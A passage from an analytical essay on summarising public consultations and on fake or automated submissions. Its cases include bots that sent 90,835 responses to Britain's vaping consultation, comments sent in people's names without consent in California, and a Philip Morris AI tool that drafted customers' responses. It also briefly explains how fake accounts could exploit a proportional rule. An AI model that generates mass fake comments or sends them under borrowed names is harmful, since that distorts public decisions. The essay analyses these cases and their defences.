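Linking each claim in a summary to its sources lets readers catch false claims and slanted wording, as they could in the parts of the Bowling Green report that cited statements. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Noveck argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest it. This is sensible, but no trial shows how often readers follow the links or find errors. Links also can't reveal an omitted comment, because the summary has no sentence about it to link from.

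A count beside each theme keeps readers from mistaking a view held by 10 people for one held by half the town. Najera and colleagues found that models reliably label positions for and against a proposal, which supports publishing those numbers. Their results also suggest that theme counts could change considerably if the organiser used another model, so those counts need more caution. As with the Japanese text maps, the organiser should count people as well as comments.

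**A list of unassigned comments** shows which views didn't fit the themes. The software's list will probably be too short, since Consult labelled far fewer answers "Other" than the Scottish officials did. An organiser could add the most unusual comments, using the method by which DeliberationBank found minority opinions. On tariffs, that method picked out 108 of the 1,000 answers, few enough for one person to read.

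Comparing several models' labels can show which comments have more than one reasonable reading. With the fixed list of categories, the four models in the SNAP study disagreed about the stance of 110 comments and chose three or more themes for another 156. Staff could read those 266 and skip most of the rest. In a smaller exercise, a human reader who saw the models' labels changed 21 of 40, but the study didn't measure whether the new labels were better.

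Agreement between models is weaker evidence because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, for this reason, a majority vote among AI judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Having people read a random sample of comments avoids the problem. If staff read 300, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from a group that makes up 1% of respondents. This would take just under two hours at the Scottish reviewers' pace. Staff would still have to recognise that the comment was important.

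**Participants' review of the draft** has the best experimental support. In the Habermas Machine study, the minority's views gained some weight in the group statement after participants criticised the first version. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's list. The organiser would adopt the list only if no group large enough to be entitled to a statement on it preferred one that was missing.

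An organiser who asks for ratings should publish them separately for people with different views. If the 10 residents who need the parking spaces rate the street summary 1 out of 5 and the other 90 rate it 4, the average is still 3.7.

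## Britain's vaping consultation: automated responses and the count they distorted

All of these checks assume that real people wrote the comments. In October 2023 the British government asked the public whether to ban tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and how to reduce vaping among children. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) judged that bots, or automated programs, had sent 90,835 of them, about 76%. The government's formal reply, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), disclosed this and based its results on the remaining 27,921.

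In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the bots in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the study as the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation.

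### What the bots answered

The form had 71 questions, four about single-use vapes, according to *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*. It also had 27 boxes for written comments. In its account of the study, Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that none of the responses that DHSC attributed to bots contained written comments. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number said they had heard about the consultation through social media.

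Maani and Gilmore don't identify the technology used to send the responses, and a short script could tick three boxes 90,000 times without any AI. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) reproduces a Mirror report that called the senders "AI robots".

They don't identify the sender either. They think the scale and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and point out that tobacco companies have tried to swamp consultations before. That history is a reason to investigate the industry, but it isn't evidence that a tobacco company ran these bots.

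### Did DHSC remove real people?

DHSC's main test was whether a response fitted the "survey flow", the path a person takes through the form. It hasn't published the exact method, but a program that sends data straight to the server can submit combinations of answers that the form wouldn't allow. For example, it could skip a compulsory question, such as this form's question about links to the tobacco industry.

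DHSC also found that the responses were often duplicates, sent at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. These signs are weaker evidence on their own. People could skip most questions, so someone who cared only about disposable vapes might have answered very few. A vape shop that let customers respond on one tablet would also have produced many similar answers from a single address.

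Few real people are likely to have failed the survey-flow test, but outsiders can't check this. DHSC refused the researchers' request for all the responses because of the cost. It then released only the content of the bots' responses, withholding their metadata and demographic answers under exemptions covering national security and law enforcement.

DHSC can reasonably keep some details secret, since they could help the next attacker, but it could still let an independent auditor examine a random sample of the removed responses in confidence. If the auditor checked 300 and found none from a real person, then very probably fewer than 1% of all the removed responses came from real people.

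### The effect on the count

Among the genuine respondents who answered the question about disposable vapes, 79.6% supported restrictions, 18% opposed them and 2.4% didn't know. Suppose that all 27,921 answered it and that every removed response opposed restrictions. Without the filter, support would have been:

**0.796 × 27,921 / 118,756 = 18.7%**

The same assumptions show how much an imperfect filter would matter.

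| Share of the removed responses put back | Number put back | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.6% | 18.0% |
| 1% | 908 | 77.1% | 20.6% |
| 10% | 9,084 | 60.1% | 38.1% |
| 19% | 17,259 | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| All | 90,835 | 18.7% | 80.7% |

Maani and Gilmore calculate that opposition would have been 81.3%, slightly higher than in the table. Their figure makes sense if roughly 1,000 genuine respondents skipped the question.

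Nearly a fifth of the removed responses would have to have come from real opponents to cancel the majority, so a few mistakes by DHSC can't have changed the result. But if a future filter let through a fifth of a similar attack, a large majority would become a tie. DHSC caught these bots partly because they were crude. Maani and Gilmore warn that bodies with less money may be unable to screen the responses they receive at all.

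The respondents were still unrepresentative of the population after the bots were removed. Although the consultation was about youth vaping, only 248 people aged 13 to 17 took part. They made up 0.9% of individual respondents, compared with 5.8% of the population in the government's table. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of respondents and 26% of the population. The 79.6% therefore measures support among those who chose to respond, and public support could be higher or lower.

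### Real names used without consent

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A spokesperson called that number unusually high in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns, and the regulator's staff confirmed the link.

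The staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders. At least three said they hadn't written to the agency or didn't know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general LA district attorney to investigate* (2026). How much doubt this casts on the other comments depends on how many people replied, since three denials out of five replies would be alarming, but three out of 500 might be due to forgetfulness.

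AI's role is less certain, since Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped" generate the emails. But using somebody's name without permission is equally wrong if a person wrote the message. It's also unclear whether the emails changed any board member's vote.

A similar dispute arose in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026, over a plan to phase out gas water heaters. An AI software company sent at least 85 comments opposing the plan, and the San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they hadn't authorised the ones in their names, according to Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026). Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company had given $150,000 to a group accused of using AI against the rule. The payment alone doesn't show that Chevron knew how the letters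 were collected.

An agency can delete bot responses in bulk once it has identified them. But when comments may have been sent in people's names without their consent, the agency has to contact those people, because some may have agreed and discarding the whole batch would silence them.

### Campaigns by real people

An organised campaign can produce as many responses as a bot attack. When Britain consulted on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. People who send a prepared text have real opinions, much like people who sign a petition. The Consultation Institute advises counting every identical email but summarising the text only once, which is a suitable way to handle these campaigns.

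Philip Morris made this harder in 2026, when the European Commission asked for comments on stricter tobacco rules. The company put up posters in tobacco shops with a code that led to an AI tool. Customers answered multiple-choice questions, and the tool could then write a first-person response for them to send (DutchNews, *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*). The Dutch parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026) stated that British American Tobacco used a similar tool.

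Philip Morris's campaign tool let customers choose from eleven "important aspects", only one of which favoured stricter rules, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the customer hadn't selected. Philip Morris denied steering the answers and called the campaign a legitimate contribution to the democratic process, but the tool's design makes that hard to accept. Although the committee campaigns against smoking, it is relaying an investigation by two Dutch broadcasters.

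The Dutch advertising watchdog later objected that Philip Morris had paid for and owned the text generator. It ruled that describing the campaign as public consultation didn't remove its "commercial character", according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

The Commission could reasonably treat these responses as evidence that customers supported the campaign. It should be more cautious about treating the arguments as the customers' own, particularly when the software had added some.

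### People who use AI to write their own view

The Dutch broadcasters ran about 65,000 of the responses through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. DutchNews reports that it flagged about 30%, and the National Committee Against Smoking gives 35%. Neither percentage measures how many opinions were fake, because the detector could flag a letter that a shopkeeper wrote in a second language and tidied up with a chatbot, as well as text from Philip Morris's tool. The committee also distinguishes AI-written responses from fake opinions, although it attributes most of the AI-written responses to the company's tool.

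Officials should treat the shopkeeper's letter like any other response. Penalising AI-written prose would most affect people who find writing difficult, who may also gain the most from help. The bots in the vaping consultation wrote nothing, so a detector of AI-written text would also have missed all of them.

Suspicion can also fall on real people. After an earlier EU consultation on tobacco tax, a Commission official suspected that thousands of largely anonymous responses submitted in the final hours were coordinated. Some appeared to be fakes in the names of public health experts, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*.

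An opinion piece in The Critic disputes this. It cites journalists at a website that promotes harm reduction, including vaping as an alternative to smoking, who analysed the responses with LLMs and found little repetition and no suspicious surges in submissions. The finding about surges directly challenges the official's account. The lack of repetition is weaker evidence, because an LLM can word the same argument in thousands of ways. Publishing the time of each response would help to settle the dispute without identifying anyone.

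### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it can stop | Cost in anonymity | Who may find it harder to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on responses per IP address | Bots that use few connections | Low, though the site must record addresses | People who share a connection in a library or hostel |
| CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software | Simple bots | Low | People with poor eyesight |
| Duplicate detection | Copied responses | Very low | Campaign supporters, if officials delete their copies |
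| Message asking the sender to confirm | Names used without consent | Moderate, since people must give contact details | People without email |
| Identity documents | Most bots and borrowed names | High, unless a separate body does the checking | People without documents, including many teenagers |
| Invitation by lot with a single-use code | Bulk responses from outside the sample | Moderate, since organisers know whom they invited | Everyone who isn't drawn |

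A limit on responses per address would probably have slowed the bots in the vaping consultation with little inconvenience to anyone else. Maani and Gilmore consider such limits and CAPTCHAs useful, but expect the incentive to manipulate consultations to remain strong. An attacker with more money could send each response from a different address.

Contacting a random sample of the listed senders takes little work and can reveal whether names were used without permission. If 10% of the names were used this way and 50 people reply, there is a 99.5% chance of finding at least one case. The result would be approximate, because people whose names were misused may be more or less likely to reply than others.

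Requiring identity documents is harder to justify in an open consultation. A shop worker might not want to criticise an employer under their own name, and a 14-year-old who vapes might not want officials to know. A separate organisation could check identities and issue anonymous codes, but people would have to trust it. A council could measure how many people the check deters by requiring it for a random half of visitors and comparing the two halves' completion rates.

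None of these checks would have solved the Philip Morris problem, because the senders were real customers. The remedy there is disclosure, but the vaping consultation only required respondents to declare links to the tobacco industry, which 307 did, and didn't directly ask about links to the vaping industry. Declarations also depend on honesty, so they are better at revealing trade associations than covert campaigns.

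Voting in person or by post offers stronger protection against automated responses. In November 2026, voters in ten American states voted on 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, calls a ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, because voters are registered and each vote counts once. Sanchez doesn't think AI caused the frustration behind these votes. In a September count of the measures, most had qualified through residents' petitions.

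Voters can't work out details such as noise limits or water supplies through a yes-or-no ballot. People can discuss these details at public hearings, which bots can't attend. However, Sanchez cites a study of 115 Californian cities in which the people who spoke at hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than their communities as a whole. Replacing an online form with a hearing would exclude many residents as well as bots.

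### Accurate summaries of false responses

Better summaries cannot correct for fake responses. The tests of Britain's Consult measure whether it assigns the right themes to each response, so a tool with a perfect score would still summarise 90,000 fake objections as if they were genuine. Linking the summary to the original comments would not help either, because readers could confirm only that a comment was in the data, not that a real person wrote it.

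Protections for minorities can help an attacker. If 100 participants are choosing comments for five places, the proportional rule means a group of 20 could claim one place. If someone adds 25 fake accounts that all approve the same comment, the threshold rises to 125 / 5 = 25, so the fake group is just large enough to claim a place.

The 90,835 automated responses to the vaping consultation would have reversed the tick-box result on disposable vapes, but they added nothing to the written comments. A campaign using an LLM could now fill all 27 text boxes with plausible and varied answers, so written reasons no longer show that a person took part.

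Respondents' reasons are still useful because officials can often judge them without knowing who sent them. Many respondents argued that restricting vapes could send people back to smoking. Officials can compare that claim with health research, and repeating it 90,000 times does not make it stronger. Personal testimony is different, because "vaping helped me quit" is evidence only if the respondent exists and is telling the truth. To rely on such accounts, officials have to contact some of the people who gave them.

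Numbers matter too, since a burden on a million people usually deserves more weight than the same burden on ten. A representative survey provides more reliable numbers than an open form. The government's reply cites a poll by YouGov and the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, in which 74% of adults in Great Britain supported restricting the promotion of vapes in shops. A similar poll question about disposable vapes would have given ministers a figure that bots on the consultation website couldn't change.
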